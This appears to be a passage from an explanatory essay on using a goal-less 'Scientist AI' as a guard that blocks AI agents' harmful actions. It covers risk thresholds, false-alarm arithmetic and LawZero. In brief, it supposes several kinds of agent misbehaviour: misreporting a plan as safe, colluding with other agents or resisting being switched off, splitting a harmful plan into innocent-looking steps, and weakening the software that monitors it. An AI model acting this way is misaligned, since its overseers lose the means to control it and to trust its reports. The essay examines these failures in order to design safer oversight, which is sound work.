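As a guard, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate were above a threshold that people had chosen. The estimate should take account of every plausible theory, weighted by how well each fits the evidence. Suppose that one theory, with a probability of 90 per cent, implies that an action is harmless, and another, with a probability of 10 per cent, implies a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The combined chance of disaster is 0.5 per cent, so a guard with a threshold of 0.1 per cent would block the action, though it would allow the action if it considered only the more probable theory.

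The case for trusting such a guard is that it has no goals beyond the accuracy of its answers, so it gains nothing from a wrong one. An agent that wants to finish a task has a reason to call its plan safe, and an agent that guards other agents might let one through in return for a favour or block people's attempts to switch the guard off. A system that aims only for accuracy has no reason to do any of these things.

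But a program that earns a good score for accurate predictions might learn to make them come true. If it predicts that a bank will fail and the customers hear about it, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues suggest fixing the training objective so that it does not depend on the program's interactions with the real world. They also suggest asking the program only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, so that influencing the customers would not improve its score.

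An owner could still use an honest predictor that has no goals of its own to pursue his goals. He could ask it which of a thousand possible actions was most likely to make him rich, take that action, and ask again. Together, the owner and the predictor would make a very capable agent. Part of the design is therefore to restrict people, by limiting who may ask questions and which questions they may ask.

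In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. Its name refers to the Zeroth Law, which protects humanity as a whole and which Asimov's robots eventually placed above the other three laws. The name is a slightly odd choice, because Asimov's Machines take their duty to humanity as a reason to manage the world's economy in secret, whereas a Scientist AI should have no duties that it could act on.

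### A thousand false alarms

A guard that nobody can corrupt will still make mistakes. Suppose that agents propose a million actions, of which 10 are harmful. The guard catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On average:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9.9 | About 1,000 |
| Allowed | 0.1 | About 998,990 |

The guard blocks almost all harmful actions, letting through one in every ten million proposals. But only about 1 per cent of the actions it blocks are harmful. If a person needs five minutes to review each blocked action, the thousand false alarms take about 83 hours. A reviewer who has just approved 99 harmless actions in a row may check the next one less carefully. For true and false alarms to be equally common, the guard's false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to one in 100,000.

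A second guard could recheck whatever the first one blocked. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, only one false alarm would remain, and the pair would still stop 98 per cent of the harmful actions. But a copy of the first guard would probably repeat its thousand false alarms.

People also have to choose the threshold for blocking an action. If blocking a harmless action costs 10 dollars in delay and allowing a harmful one causes a million dollars in damage, the guard should block any action with more than a one in 100,000 chance of harm. Testing whether a guard can judge such small chances would take a great many trials, because a million actions that each carried exactly that risk would produce only about ten cases of harm. Nobody can run this test for a disaster that could happen only once, so people would have to rely on the guard's theories.

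Small risks also add up. If agents take a million actions that each have a one in 200,000 chance of causing the same damage, the guard allows every one of them, and about five cause that damage. The guard would have to track the total risk as well as the risk of each action. An agent might also divide a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent, so the guard would need to see more than one step at a time.

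Like Asimov's Laws, a guard cannot stop a machine that runs without it, and a criminal with his own copy of a capable model will run it without a guard. The many defending AIs are meant to deal with that criminal, which is a good reason to want both them and guards.

A guard can also fail if the system it watches can change it. For example, a company might use agents to maintain its software, including the program that monitors them. An agent told to fix whatever is slowing the software down might take this as permission to weaken the monitoring.

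Such an agent could change the guard itself instead of deceiving it about particular actions. Removing the guard's goals would not prevent this. Peterson and colleagues had similarly argued that enforcement of rules for AIs in general is only as secure as the computers it runs on. The obvious remedy is to run the guard on separate machines that the agents cannot alter. People will still have to maintain those machines, even at a company that uses agents for most of its software work.
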